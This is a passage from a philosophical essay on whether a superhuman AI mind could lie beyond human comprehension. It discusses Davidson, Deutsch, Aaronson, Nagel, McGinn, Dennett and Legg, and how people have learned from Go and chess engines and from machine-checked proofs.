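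Wolfram thinks that science can narrow the gap between our minds and alien ones. His example is the motion of the planets, which people once found mysterious and can now describe mathematically. But astronomers explained the planets as physical objects, without attributing beliefs or desires to them, and there is no sign that the planets meant anything that this explanation missed.

### How much has to be shared

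Davidson's argument shows at most that any mind could be partly interpreted, and interpretation is only one of the four grades of comprehension. If he is right, anything with a mind must have some beliefs and aims that an interpreter could identify. This requirement is fairly easy to meet. If an AGI prevented every power cut in a country by methods nobody understood, engineers would still have good reason to think that it aimed to keep the power on and knew something about the grid.

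His argument doesn't imply that people could predict what such a system would do next, follow its reasoning, or grasp all of its concepts. The theorem about natural latents guarantees a translation for some concepts without relying on the principle of charity, but it assumes that the two minds make the same predictions, and a more capable mind might not make the same predictions as a human.

Davidson says only that we must count others right "in most matters", and it is hard to know how to tally beliefs. A machine could agree with us that 1 is less than 2, that 2 is less than 3, and so on for a billion numbers, and also about the location of every building on Earth. If it also held a few thousand beliefs that no human could ever translate, they would be a tiny fraction of the total, but they might include everything that mattered to its plans.

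## The view that people can understand anything that can be understood

The physicist David Deutsch, who founded the theory of quantum computing, argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that people can come to understand anything that can be explained. If this claim, known as explanatory universality, is right, a machine might hold a few thousand beliefs that nobody had yet translated, but people could learn what they meant with enough time and help.

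### Guesses and criticism

Deutsch takes his account of learning from the philosopher Karl Popper. In this account, people guess at explanations rather than extract them from what they see. They look for faults in their guesses by argument and experiment, and keep whatever survives. In *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, Deutsch gives the example of copying a man who cuts a groove in some wood and gathers dry kindling to put in it. To copy him successfully, a watcher has to guess what he is trying to achieve and what each action contributes. Otherwise she can't tell which details matter, such as the depth of the groove, and which don't, such as the tune he is humming.

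Guessing is essential because evidence can only help her choose between ideas she already has. If she thinks there is a 60% chance that the groove is for lighting a fire and a 40% chance that it is decoration, she can adjust those figures as she watches, but adjusting them will not give her a third idea.

Deutsch believes this ability evolved because it helped people learn their culture, not because it helped them invent things. If invention had been the benefit, he argues, progress would have been rapid from the start, but early people made hardly any for hundreds of thousands of years. An ability first used to copy skills such as making campfires has since produced quantum theory, so it reaches well beyond the problems that shaped it, though it could still have limits we haven't met.

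Deutsch thinks that people's ability to explain has no limit, and that some systems for writing numbers are universal in a similar way. Roman numerals need new symbols for ever larger numbers, whereas ten digits and place value can express every whole number. An eleventh digit would make some numbers shorter to write, but it wouldn't let us write any new ones. If the ability to explain is similar, a mind that has it can be slower or less well informed than another, but not a lower kind of mind.

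### What one computer can do for another

Part of Deutsch's case rests on Turing's 1936 proof that a single machine could do the work of any other machine of the same general type if it had a description of that machine to follow. This is why one laptop can play chess, edit photographs and forecast the weather.

In an essay that the Oxford Martin School (2012) carried, Deutsch also writes that a general-purpose computer with enough time and memory can emulate whatever the laws of physics require physical objects to do, in as much detail as anyone likes. Brains are physical objects, so a computer could emulate them too. Deutsch's claim is less certain than Turing's theorem because it depends on what the laws of physics are, but he holds that it follows from the known ones.

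People can also act as universal computers. Deutsch points out in Sana's podcast interview *David Deutsch* that a person can simulate a universal Turing machine by doing mental arithmetic. He concludes in *Beyond Reward and Punishment* that "human brains can think anything that AGIs can", apart from limits of speed and memory. Technology can remove those limits, because people can use the same technology that makes a computer think faster than a brain to speed up their own thinking.

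This argument is about hardware, and Deutsch accepts that a person, a chess engine and a language model all have equally universal hardware. They differ in the programs they run. A laptop with only a calculator installed could run any program, but it can't explain a rainbow. If people are universal explainers, the program in their heads must make them so, and Turing's theorem doesn't show that a program which guesses and criticises can reach every explanation. Someone who typed letters at random for ever would eventually type every explanation, but she would also have to recognise the right ones.

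It is established that one universal computer can simulate any other. The view also relies on the contested premise that understanding is universal in the same way. Deutsch argues for this premise but has not proved it.

### An AGI as a person

Deutsch also takes Popper's argument to imply that all thinking beings, biological or artificial, must create explanations in fundamentally the same way. He concludes that an AGI would be a person, and that to understand it we would need the notions we use to understand one another, such as culture, creativity, disobedience and morality. An AGI could learn to win at chess, but it could also refuse to play, invent a new game, or give up a winning position for a more interesting one.

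The likeness this guarantees is rather abstract. Any process that finds something new has to produce candidates and reject most of them. Natural selection does this without thinking, and AlphaProof does it with formal proofs. Deutsch holds that a thinker must also invent and revise its own aims and standards. But two thinkers could do all this and still start from different guesses, make different mistakes and add numbers by different methods. Deutsch himself says that people are "unfathomably different" from one another.

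He doesn't think language models share this ability. In the Sana interview, he says they let him write perhaps twice as fast and he expects them to speed up progress, but their direction is "almost the opposite" of AGI. In his 2019 essay, he contrasts AGI with chess programs, which have improved by narrowing their search ever further to moves that lead to a fixed goal. He argues that an AGI has to be free to change its goal. Adding 357 to 753 is mindless, in his view, because the objective is settled in advance, whereas a gardener figures out what the garden should be while working on it.

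If Deutsch is right, we can learn little about how an AGI would reason from experiments on language models, because the models lack the ability that would make an AGI think as we do. But he infers that they lack it largely from what developers train them to do, which doesn't show what the networks compute. The similar argument by Floridi and colleagues has the same problem.

It is also unclear what evidence would change Deutsch's mind. He told interviewers that the sign of an approaching AGI would be a theory of general intelligence, not anything a machine did. But according to The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*, he accepted a test proposed by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Deutsch would be convinced if a future GPT-8 solved the problem of quantum gravity and could explain why it chose that problem and how it solved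 it. A model could pass that test before anyone had a theory of general intelligence. Solving a problem set by a researcher wouldn't be enough, because Deutsch sees thinking as mainly choosing one's motivations.

### Running a program without understanding it

The philosopher John Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese, alone in a room with a rulebook. People pass him questions in Chinese, and he follows the rules to produce answers that convince them he knows the language. Searle used the example to argue that running a program is not enough for understanding. Many people reply that the man and the rulebook together understand Chinese, but even if they are right, the man himself still doesn't. Likewise, if someone worked through an AGI's program by hand, the AGI might understand its own ideas while that person knew nothing about them.

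Deutsch has had a milder version of this experience. Grover's algorithm lets a quantum computer search an unsorted list faster than an ordinary computer can. He says in the Sana interview that he can go through it line by line and prove that it works, but has no intuition of why it does. Poincaré would have said that Deutsch hadn't fully understood the proof. The example shows that running a program and understanding it are different abilities, but it doesn't show a permanent limit, because Deutsch may yet find the intuition.

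Deutsch has a reply that doesn't depend on working by hand. In *David Deutsch*, another podcast interview, Dwarkesh Patel asked him why AGIs would be no more fundamentally intelligent than people. Deutsch brought up the astronomer Martin Rees, who thinks extraterrestrials might grasp something as far beyond us as quantum mechanics is beyond apes, because their brains suit such ideas and ours don't. Deutsch answered that any special part of a brain can only exchange electrical and chemical signals with the other parts. If someone were born without the part needed for love or mathematical insight, a device that computed the same signals could replace it and give that person the missing ability. We could equip ourselves for the extraterrestrials' ideas in the same way.

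This shows how a person might become someone who understands, but not that people as they are could understand. Deutsch also thinks that an ape could acquire a fully human intellect if someone made intricate enough changes to its neurons, but that doesn't mean apes can understand quantum mechanics. He would say that the ape needs a new program while we need only more speed and memory, but whether speed and memory would be enough for us is the point in dispute. If an idea required a kind of program that we lack, we would be in the ape's position, and the idea would be beyond us in principle.

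### People who struggle to read

Patel himself objected that between 21% and 24% of Americans score at the lowest level of a national survey of adult literacy, which means they can't find the expiry date on a driving licence or add up a bank deposit slip. He argued that if people are universal explainers, these adults should be able to learn quantum computing, or even invent it.

Deutsch answered that they could. Brain damage can prevent someone from learning to read, but he thinks a quarter of the population is far too many for that explanation, so the cause must be in what they have learned and what they want. His example was a man who would like to speak Mandarin, but not enough to learn it. Some of Deutsch's relatives had to move to an unfamiliar country, and soon spoke languages they had never wanted to know. A person who thinks in terms of pride and fear instead of logic would have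 to learn much more than a language to understand quantum computers, but Deutsch sees this as learning another culture.

Patel then said that the IQ scores of identical twins raised in different families have a correlation of 0.8. This is hard to explain if differences in ability come from culture. Deutsch suggested that parents might unknowingly respond to some trait that identical twins share, and that this treatment might affect the twins' intelligence. Such a trait is possible, but he had no evidence for it. Elsewhere he is impatient with such possibilities, saying that there are too many "what ifs" to choose between.

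Even if Patel is right about the twins, the scores measure how well people do after an ordinary upbringing. Explanatory universality is about what they could learn with unlimited time and good teaching, so differences in speed don't refute it. Only a person who could never learn a certain idea would refute it, and no finite course of lessons can show that someone never could. This makes Deutsch's claim very hard to test.

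Even if most people never understood an AGI, one person who did would be enough to show that it wasn't beyond human comprehension. Patel's example matters more as a reason to think that everyone else, including physicists, may have a limit to what they can understand. If some healthy adults have such a limit, the ability to explain isn't all or nothing.

### Limits that nobody would notice

People with such a limit on what they could understand might not know they had it. Thomas Nagel gives the example of adults whose minds never develop beyond those of nine-year-olds. Everything we have understood is something we can understand, so we should expect a long record of success whether or not other things are beyond us. Manheim, in *Davidmanheim's Shortform*, makes a similar objection to the idea that we could probably understand a superintelligent machine's inventions if someone taught us. He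 writes that we could if the inventions were of a kind we can imagine, but that supposing they are assumes the conclusion.

Deutsch replies that anyone who calls something impossible must explain why. Without an explanation, one could raise the same doubt about anything, such as whether a robot had replaced Patel a minute earlier. He compares believing in a realm that we can never understand to believing that the top of Mount Olympus is inaccessible because gods live there.

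He also argues that mathematically proven limits restrict us less than people fear. If a law of physics contained a function f that no computer could evaluate, we would be unable to make some predictions, but we could still write down the law and study the properties of f.

His demand for an explanation is reasonable when someone claims to know of a particular limit, but the claim that there are no limits needs one just as much. His example of the function shows that we can understand something we can't calculate, provided we can form the concept of it. People who suspect that our minds are cognitively closed to some truths doubt that we can always form the concepts we would need.

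Axio (2025) argues in *The Universality Misconception in AI* that people would have limits because a literally universal explainer would have to handle unlimited complexity, which no finite system can do. Axio places people on a continuum, far more general than a chess engine but well short of universal.

Gustav Söderström, an executive at Spotify, raised a similar worry with Deutsch in the Sana interview. He asked whether our small brains can understand everything only because everything reduces to something simple. Deutsch said no, and added that pencil and paper or a computer solves the problem. Paper can store an explanation too long to remember, but Poincaré's reader could have had every step of the proof on paper without seeing how the steps fit together.

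People usually deal with long explanations by treating large parts of them as single ideas. A mathematician can use a theorem without thinking about its proof, and an engineer can use an engine without thinking about each valve. This works only if the parts can be summarised. The table of shortest solutions to the Rubik's cube may have no useful summary, and even someone who knew the whole table might not understand why those solutions are the shortest.

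Deutsch could say that such a table contains nothing to understand, since he claims only that people can understand what can be explained. That is fair, but it depends on what counts as an explanation. If an explanation is whatever people can understand, his claim is true by definition and we learn nothing from it about other minds. If an explanation can be anything that a much more capable mind would find illuminating, his claim is important, but we would need a reason to think that people could always find it illuminating too.

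### Thirty-two thousand years for one word

In *The Singularity Is Far*, the theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson reaches much the same conclusion as Deutsch. He doubts that future AIs could be as incomprehensible to us as we are to dogs. Above a certain threshold, every computer can simulate every other, so there is a ceiling on what computers can compute. The reasoning behind the dog comparison, he writes, might lead us to expect some kind of computer to be as far beyond Turing machines as Turing machines are beyond finite automata, which have only a small fixed memory. If a being thought ten thousand times as fast as we do, we could still follow it in "extreme slow motion".

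Aaronson later stated this as a conjecture: for every AI that could exist in the physical world, there is some number k such that a reasonably intelligent person could understand the AI perfectly well if it ran k times more slowly. He allowed that k might be as large as 10²⁰. At that rate, one second of the AI's thinking would take about three trillion years, more than 200 times the age of the universe.

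The conjecture goes further than the theorem about simulation. We might get an immortal dog to run a program that does calculus by training it to move symbols according to rules, but the dog wouldn't understand calculus however slowly the program ran. Aaronson has to assume that people differ from the dog in some way that means slowing the program down would be enough for them to understand it.

Present language models are already far beyond what anyone could work through by hand. To produce a token, a model typically uses each of its active parameters, the adjustable numbers involved in that step, in about one multiplication and one addition. With 500 billion active parameters, that makes

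2 × 500 billion = 10¹² operations for one token

A person who did one operation a second without rest would need 10¹² seconds, or about 32,000 years, to compute one token. An answer of a thousand tokens would take 32 million years. If all eight billion people on Earth divided the work perfectly, they would finish a token in about two minutes, but perhaps none of them would know what the answer was about.

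Sharing the work helps here because the number of human steps is proportional to the number of machine steps. A quantum computer's work could be much harder to work through by hand. As far as anyone knows, describing the state of 300 quantum bits can take 2³⁰⁰ numbers, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, so there would not be enough matter to write them all down. Deutsch could reply that people would use quantum computers as tools too.

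These figures measure how long it would take to copy a machine's computation, not how long it would take to understand it. People can understand a gas through its temperature and pressure without following each molecule, and researchers learned how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 without doing the model's calculations by hand. If an AGI's reasoning has a short explanation in terms we can learn, people might understand it in an afternoon. But universality doesn't guarantee that such an explanation exists, and without one it implies only that we could follow the computation if we had millions of years.

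Whether that would count as comprehension depends partly on what we want to know. If we want to know whether an AGI would have a different kind of mind from ours, it matters that we could understand it given enough time. But we don't usually say people know something just because they have a method that would eventually find it. Aaronson gives an example in an essay on why philosophers should care about computational complexity, the study of how much time and memory problems require. The largest prime number known when he wrote was 2⁴³¹¹²⁶⁰⁹ − 1. The next prime is just as definite, and a simple program would eventually find it, but nobody would say we know it. Aaronson's explanation is that we have a fast method for writing out the digits of the first number, but no method that we can prove is fast for finding the second.

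By this standard, people don't understand an AGI if understanding it would take them a million years of work. A doctor who had to decide today whether to follow its advice would be no better off than if she could not understand its reasoning even in principle.

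## The view that minds beyond human comprehension are possible

More time would not help someone whose mind could never form the ideas she needed. In the sixth chapter of *The View from Nowhere* (1986), Thomas Nagel argued that we may all be in that position. He was attacking the claim that whatever exists must be something we could possibly conceive. He called this claim a form of idealism and thought it "crazily self-important", since we are such a small part of the universe. His argument runs roughly as follows:

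1. People with a permanent mental age of nine can never conceive much of what we know.
2. What we know about is real all the same, so the limits of their minds are not limits on what exists.
3. There could be beings whose minds are as far above ours as ours are above those people's, and nothing shows that there couldn't.
4. Therefore, there may be things that we could never conceive.

The conclusion is about what exists, not about minds, but the beings in the third premise might conceive of some of these things and would then have thoughts that no human could have.

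### Who counts as one of us

Edward (2009), in *Nagel on Conceivability*, calls something possibly conceivable by a person if she could one day come to conceive it, even if she can't now. Someone who has never seen or heard of snow can't think that it is snowing, but she could after somebody showed her snow and taught her the word. Nagel's argument is therefore about what people could never learn, rather than what they happen not to know.

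Nagel doesn't define "us". Edward infers that he means people whose mental faculties are not dramatically better or worse than his own. On that definition, someone whose abilities improved dramatically through Deutsch's added brain parts would no longer be one of us.

The definition is vague, because a thousand small improvements might turn one of us into a superior being without any single one being dramatic. But a vague boundary can still separate clear cases, just as a nine-year-old is clearly a child and a forty-year-old is clearly an adult, even though no particular birthday marks the change.

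Edward doesn't think Nagel refuted his opponents. As Nagel presents them, they point out that to think of something inconceivable we have to use general ideas, such as existing or being true. They claim that these ideas can't apply to anything beyond what our more specific ideas of the kinds of things that can exist cover. Nagel answers with the example of the nine-year-olds. Edward replies that the example explains why their claim seems wrong but doesn't show what is wrong with their reasons for it, such as Davidson's appeal to Tarski. He compares Nagel's answer to arguing against determinism by explaining why people find free will intuitive.

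The example shows more than Edward allows. A nine-year-old can think, correctly, that there are truths of mathematics she doesn't understand, and she would still be right if she never came to understand them. Her general idea of truth covers more than her specific ideas do, and Nagel's opponents need to explain why ours can't.

### The child at the chessboard

Edward prefers a different argument. In it, two people are playing chess while a child who knows the rules watches. One player resigns, and the child asks why. They tell her that the other player could have forced checkmate in four moves and show her how on the board, but she can't follow the explanation. Tests show that she can follow simpler cases but will never be able to follow one like this. *Thomas Nagel’s view that Davidson is an idealist* gives a shorter version, in which she can understand a checkmate in two moves but not in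 four.

The explanation quickly gets longer as checkmate gets further away. If the losing player always has 30 legal replies, the players must deal with all 30 replies to the first move to show that checkmate in two is certain. For checkmate in four, they must deal with three replies in a row, or 30 × 30 × 30 = 27,000 sequences. Real positions of this kind usually allow far fewer replies, but the number of sequences still tends to multiply with each move.

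The child knows what a king, a move and a checkmate are, so she has all the concepts in the explanation. Edward concludes that a language can express truths that some of its speakers could never understand. Davidson denied that another language could express truths that ours can't. He could still accept that we can express some truths we could never understand, so Edward thinks Nagel was wrong to call him an idealist. Edward's conclusion also means that a mind could be beyond our comprehension even if it used only concepts we already have.

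Edward's example is less convincing as evidence of a limit in principle. With enough paper, the child could check all 27,000 sequences one at a time. She would then know that checkmate was certain but, like Poincaré's reader, might not see why. Paper might help her a great deal if seeing why means finding a pattern in the sequences, but not if it means holding more in her mind at once than she ever could.

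### Martians who also speak English

A defender of Davidson could point out that the child and the players have much in common. They agree about where the pieces are and who resigned, and each knows more or less what the others want. If superior beings were related to us in the same way, we could interpret much of what they said and did.

In 1987 the philosopher Timothy Williamson argued that we might be unable to understand much of what another mind thinks. He imagined highly intelligent Martians who speak English as well as their own language, and who tell us that only their duller expressions have English equivalents. He suggested that cats can think some simple thoughts but can't think about complex numbers, so creatures could evolve whose thoughts are as closed to us as ours are to cats.

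Mantykoski (2006), in *Untranslatable Languages*, replies that this misunderstands Davidson, who held that creatures without language have no thoughts at all. On that view, cats are not at the bottom of a scale that continues up through us to the Martians. Mantykoski separates intelligence, which comes in degrees, from rationality, which every user of a language has. If the Martians have a language, they could add words for their concepts to English, just as mathematicians added "Hausdorff space", which is part of English even if many English speakers could never grasp it.

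The objection about cats does not apply to Nagel's example, because nine-year-olds can talk. Mantykoski's other point may save Davidson's claim about languages, but in making it he concedes much of what Williamson wanted to say about minds. He allows that some people may be biologically unable to grasp certain concepts, and that we may be too stupid to grasp the Martians'. He calls this a limit in practice. But if no human could understand the new words in our dictionaries even with unlimited time and teaching, human minds would be limited in principle, whatever that implied about English.

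Mantykoski also considers a "superlanguage", which would be as far beyond language as language is beyond what we share with our pets. He says it wouldn't be a language and would have nothing to do with truth. Even so, if Martians used it to design spacecraft we couldn't design, they would have a way of thinking that was closed to us, whatever we called it.

### Closed minds

The philosopher Colin McGinn introduced the term "cognitive closure" for limits on what a type of mind can understand. In *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?*, he applies it to both properties and theories. A type of mind is closed to a theory if its ways of forming concepts could never let it understand the theory. Monkeys are presumably closed to the property of being an electron, even though electrons are real.

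McGinn also describes a mind that can form ideas only by copying what it has perceived, as Hume thought human minds do. Such a mind could never form the idea of an atom, because it could never perceive one. But it might notice that sugar disappears in hot tea, wonder why, and remain puzzled forever.

McGinn thinks we are in a similar position when we ask how the brain produces consciousness. He is sure that some natural property of the brain explains it, but he thinks we can't form a concept of that property. Looking inwards shows us our experiences but not how they depend on the brain. A full theory would also have to explain how a bat's brain produces the experience of finding its way by echoes. McGinn argues that we couldn't understand that part of the theory without knowing what the experience is like, and he thinks no human can know that. Kuhn, in *McGinn’s Ultimate Mystery (Mysterianism)*,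 quotes him as calling the bond between mind and brain "a mystery that human intelligence will never unravel". Nagel (1998) described his own position as close to McGinn's, "but without his pessimism".

If McGinn is right about bats, we can't understand how a bat's experience feels, so part of an ordinary animal's mind is already beyond us, even though bats aren't cleverer than we are. But people might still be able to work out, step by step, how a bat locates a moth.

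McGinn built on the work of Noam Chomsky and Jerry Fodor. *The end of science?* (Boudry, Vlerick and Edis, 2020) compares their versions with his. Chomsky distinguishes problems, which people can in principle solve, from mysteries, which they can't. He thinks that anyone who accepts modern biology must accept that human understanding has limits, because the mind is part of a biological organism. Fodor argues, without relying on biology, that every finite mind has a built-in structure that restricts what it can represent, so there are bound to be "thoughts that we are unequipped to think". This would also apply to an AGI. If its structure differed from ours, it might be unable to understand some things that we can, and each mind would be partly beyond the other's comprehension.

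But a fixed structure doesn't always leave something out, as Deutsch's example of place value shows. Fodor is right that our minds have some structure, but we would need to know what that structure is before concluding that there are thoughts we can't have.

Arguments from evolution don't settle the matter either. The psychologist Steven Pinker argues that natural selection would not have given us brains that could understand the whole universe, because they would have used energy on something our ancestors didn't need. Other writers reply that large brains use a lot of energy and would not have evolved unless they made the world intelligible. Both arguments are about the world our ancestors lived in, where they had to understand each other and the animals they hunted, but never a mind much more capable than their own.

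### Brains with pencils

Dennett (1991), in *The Brain and its Boundaries*, agreed that some things might in principle always be beyond human understanding, but objected that McGinn had hardly looked at the tools people use to extend their minds. A brain without pencil and paper, Dennett wrote, probably couldn't grasp long division, let alone calculus. The most powerful of these tools is language. Chomsky and Fodor both believed that people can understand an unlimited number of sentences, so Dennett asked why those shouldn't include the ones that best express the answers to our hardest questions.

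One answer is that an unlimited supply may still leave things out, just as the infinitely many even numbers don't include 7. The example of Edward's child also shows how someone could understand every word of an explanation without understanding the explanation itself.

Dennett was unconvinced by the example of the monkey that can't understand electrons, because the monkey can't understand questions about electrons either. It "isn't baffled, not even a little bit". He asked for an example of a creature that definitely understands a question but could never understand the answer. Edward's child would be one, if she existed, because she understands her own question when she asks why the player resigned.

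Vlerick and Boudry (2017), in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, accuse McGinn of confusing representational closure, where we can't produce a true theory of something, with psychological closure, where we have a true theory but can't make intuitive sense of it. McGinn claims that the true theory of consciousness is out of reach, but his evidence is that the subject baffles us. Quantum mechanics baffles us too, and physicists use it to make extremely accurate predictions. A theory can also be easy to grasp and false, like Ptolemy's account of the sun and planets circling the Earth.

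Boudry and colleagues illustrate the difference with the tesseract, the four-dimensional equivalent of a cube. Mathematicians can describe its properties precisely, although perhaps nobody can picture it. To make a cube, take two copies of a square and join each corner of one to the matching corner of the other. That gives 4 + 4 = 8 corners and 4 + 4 + 4 = 12 edges. To make a tesseract, do the same with two cubes:

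- corners: 8 + 8 = 16
- edges: 12 + 12 + 8 = 32

People can know true things about a tesseract, a four-dimensional cube, without being able to imagine one. Similarly, an AGI might have thoughts that nobody could picture but that people could still describe and reason about. Being unable to picture something is therefore weak evidence that we can't comprehend it.

Tools can also combine the work of many people. Boudry and colleagues suggest that no single scientist understands every detail of the discovery of the Higgs boson, but that the scientific community does. By this standard, if a thousand engineers each understood one part of a machine's plan and nobody understood the whole, people would understand the plan. That might be enough to repair it or to catch many of its mistakes, but any engineer who had to judge the whole plan would be relying on the other 999.

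Boudry and colleagues want anyone who calls something a permanent mystery to show that no possible combination of tools would bring us closer to solving it. Nobody could show this, because nobody can list every tool people might invent. Like Deutsch's demand for an explanation, their demand counts more against McGinn, who claims to have found a particular mystery, than against Nagel, who claims only that there may be things we could never conceive.

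They also think a limit would more likely appear as progress becoming slower and more expensive than as a sudden stop. If the first insight into a machine's thinking took a year, and each one after that took twice as long as the one before, the tenth would take 512 years. No particular insight would be impossible, but people would eventually have to stop.

### What a greater mind will do

The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge argued in 1993 that we cannot foresee what minds greater than ours will do. If he is right, we could not comprehend such minds at one of the four grades, prediction. But the chess spectator can't predict the program's moves either, and she still knows it is trying to win.

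Shane Legg, who later cofounded DeepMind, showed in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006) how little it takes to be unpredictable. For any program that reads a sequence of 0s and 1s and guesses the next digit, there is a sequence it always gets wrong. A second program can produce that sequence by running the predictor and writing the opposite of each guess.

Suppose the predictor guesses whichever digit has been more common so far, and guesses 0 if there is a tie. It starts with a tie, so it guesses 0 and the second program writes 1. Now 1 is more common, so the predictor guesses 1 and the program writes 0. That makes another tie, and the sequence continues 101010 forever. The predictor is wrong every time, even though a child could continue the pattern. The second program is not a greater mind than the predictor, and anyone who reads it can see exactly what it is doing.

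Legg used this result to prove that powerful predictors must be complex. He measured complexity by the length in bits of the shortest program that does the job, written K. A predictor learns a sequence if, after some point, it never makes another mistake. Legg allowed it unlimited time, memory and data. His theorem is that if a predictor p can learn every computable sequence of complexity n or less, then

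K(p) > n − c

where c is a fixed number that doesn't depend on n or p.

The proof uses a sequence that p always predicts wrongly. A program only slightly longer than p can produce this sequence, so the sequence is at most slightly more complex than p. Since p can learn every sequence of complexity n or less, this one must have a complexity greater than n. The complexity of p must therefore be nearly n or more. A predictor that could learn every sequence with a complexity of up to a million bits would itself need about a million bits.

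We may still be able to understand such a predictor. Legg describes one that is hardly more complex than the theorem requires. It runs every program of up to n bits side by side, finds one whose output matches the sequence so far, and predicts that program's next digit. It also needs the number of these programs that go on producing digits forever, so that it can determine how many to wait for. When n is 1,000, this number takes up to about 1,021 bits to store. It accounts for nearly all the predictor's complexity, and the method itself can be described in a paragraph.

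A table that gave the best move for every chess position would be far more complex than a table of solutions to the Rubik's cube, but anybody could understand what it was and how to use it. With either table, they might not know why a particular entry was right. Human brains are complex too, and people interpret one another every day. Complexity makes a mind harder to understand only if no simpler description tells us what we want to know.

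The theorem also applies less to realistic machines than it seems to. Legg shows that the predictor has to be complex only because some sequences take an enormous amount of computation to produce. A single short program can learn every sequence whose nth digit takes fewer than 2ⁿ steps to compute, although it would be too slow to be practical. Legg notes that powerful predictors must still be complex if the measure of complexity includes running time. But an AGI wouldn't need to learn every sequence up to some level of complexity, only the patterns it was likely to encounter.

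Legg's last theorem comes closer to a limit on comprehension. For any consistent formal system that can state such claims, there is some level of power, n, beyond which the system can't prove that any particular predictor is that powerful. Legg puts this level at around 1,000 for reasonable systems. Even if someone correctly told us that a predictor was well above that level, we could never prove it from our axioms.

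This limit on proof would also apply to a superhuman machine that used the same axioms. The machine might adopt stronger axioms, but we might do that too. Vlerick and Boudry don't count such cases as cognitive closure, because closure has to come from the limits of a particular kind of mind, not from something that would stop even a perfect one. We also understand what the unprovable statement means, so we haven't failed to grasp a concept.

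### Thinking of a thought without having it

None of these arguments could give an example of a thought that no human could have, because we would have to understand the thought to recognise the example. We can only describe such thoughts indirectly, for example as whatever a certain machine was thinking at noon. Nagel conceded that conceiving that something may exist is not the same as conceiving it adequately. But conceiving that it may exist is still a way of thinking about it. Edward's child can think about the reason the player resigned, and be right that there is one, without being able to understand it.

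Fodor reviewed McGinn's book in the London Review of Books, under the title *Too hard for our kind of mind*, and questioned whether this idea has much substance. He wrote that the only substantive notion of explanation we have is explanation for us. He therefore asked how an explanation only God could understand would differ from no explanation at all.

The chess game suggests an answer. The winning player would probably go wrong somewhere in the next four moves if she had no explanation of how to force checkmate, but with one she can win against any defence, and do it again in other positions. The child can see this difference even though she can't follow the explanation. Likewise, if an AGI prevented every power cut, that would be good evidence that it understood something we didn't, even if no human could follow its methods. Fodor's doubt is harder to answer if nobody, human or otherwise,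 ever has the explanation.

A description can be incoherent without seeming so. There is no largest prime number, for example, but someone who knew no mathematics might wonder how many digits it had. If you multiply all the primes up to any supposed largest one and add 1, the result can't be divided by any of them, so there must be a larger prime. The phrase "a mind that no human could comprehend" might contradict itself in the same way.

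Nagel's example is a good reason to think that the idea of a mind beyond human comprehension isn't contradictory. If there really are people who could never have some of the thoughts that others have, then one mind can be partly beyond another's comprehension. The idea would be contradictory only if something special about ordinary adults kept them from being the ones who can't understand. Deutsch and Aaronson have proposed something like this. They think that minds above a certain threshold can all understand one another, given enough time. If anyone proved this, a mind beyond our comprehension in principle would be impossible, as a largest prime number is. So far it is a conjecture, and no known law of nature makes the human brain the most capable one possible.

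The example supports only the possibility of a mind that is partly beyond our comprehension. A person with a mental age of nine knows a great deal about what other adults want and believe, and can often tell when they are pleased, mistaken or lying. Nobody has a comparable example of one thinker who could make no sense of another at all, and the idea of a mind that nobody could interpret may well be as empty as Davidson thought.

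## What happens when people try to follow superhuman machine reasoning

People already have some experience of trying to follow reasoning stronger than their own. Machines play chess and Go far better than any person, and in 2026 they began to prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for generations. In each case people knew the machine's goal and could see its moves or its proof, but how much more they understood has varied widely.

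### Moves that experts could learn from

In March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest Go players in history, by four games to one. Its 37th move in the second game astonished the commentators, and some at first thought it was a mistake. AlphaGo placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge at a stage when players normally prefer the third or fourth. A network in the program, trained to predict human moves, estimated the chance of a human playing that move at about 1 in 10,000.

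Nobody watching had predicted the move, though it was clear to them all that AlphaGo was playing to win. Commentators could later explain what the move had achieved, using ideas that Go players already had, such as influence over the centre of the board. But an explanation given after the result is weak evidence of understanding, because it is easy to find merits in a move that won.

How people played afterwards is better evidence. Minkyu Shin and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, used a strong Go program to grade more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. The professionals made noticeably better decisions after superhuman programs appeared, and played more moves that broke with earlier games. Some of the improvement could come from memorising openings the programs often played,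 without understanding them.

AlphaZero is a harder test because it learned chess only by playing against itself. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023, published in PNAS in 2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues searched AlphaZero's network for concepts missing from human chess and tried to teach them to four top grandmasters.

The network turns each position into a long list of numbers. The researchers took a line of play that AlphaZero selected and a worse one that it had searched, then looked for a weighted sum of these numbers that was higher at each step of the better line than at the same step of the worse one. They used as few of the numbers as possible. Such a sum measures something that sets the better line apart from the worse one, even if chess players have no name for it.

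Most such sums would be useless to a person, so the researchers tested them in two ways. They trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions where the supposed concept was prominent, then checked whether it found the stronger version's moves in other similar positions. They also compared human games with AlphaZero's and kept the concepts that were easier to build from patterns in AlphaZero's games than from those in human games.

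Each grandmaster tried to solve positions that illustrated a concept, studied AlphaZero's moves in them, and then tried new positions that illustrated the same concept. All four did better on the new positions than on the first set. They learned from the examples alone, with no explanation in words.

The study had four players and no comparison group, so practice may account for some of the gain. If the gain is real, the grandmasters made progress towards the fourth grade of comprehension, which is grasping the concepts, without following AlphaZero's calculations step by step. Schut and colleagues conclude that AlphaZero's additional knowledge is not beyond human grasp. That conclusion is too general, because their first test discarded any concept that a weaker network couldn't learn from examples, so the grandmasters never saw the concepts that would have been hardest to teach.

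### How a computer can certify a proof that nobody has grasped

A chess program's victories show that its moves are good. In mathematics, a proof assistant can similarly show that a machine's arguments are correct. The most popular one is Lean. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) explains that mathematicians formalise a proof by rewriting it as code that Lean can check.

To prove on paper that the square of an even number is even, it is enough to write that if n = k + k, then n × n = n × k + n × k. In Lean, the author has to define "even", name the number that gives n × n when added to itself, and cite the rule for multiplying out a bracket. A small part of Lean called the kernel checks every step against basic logical axioms. According to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, programmers have written versions of the kernel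 in several languages, so that a bug in one is unlikely to affect the others. The kernel checks proofs of any length in the same way, and nobody needs to understand the overall argument for the check to work.

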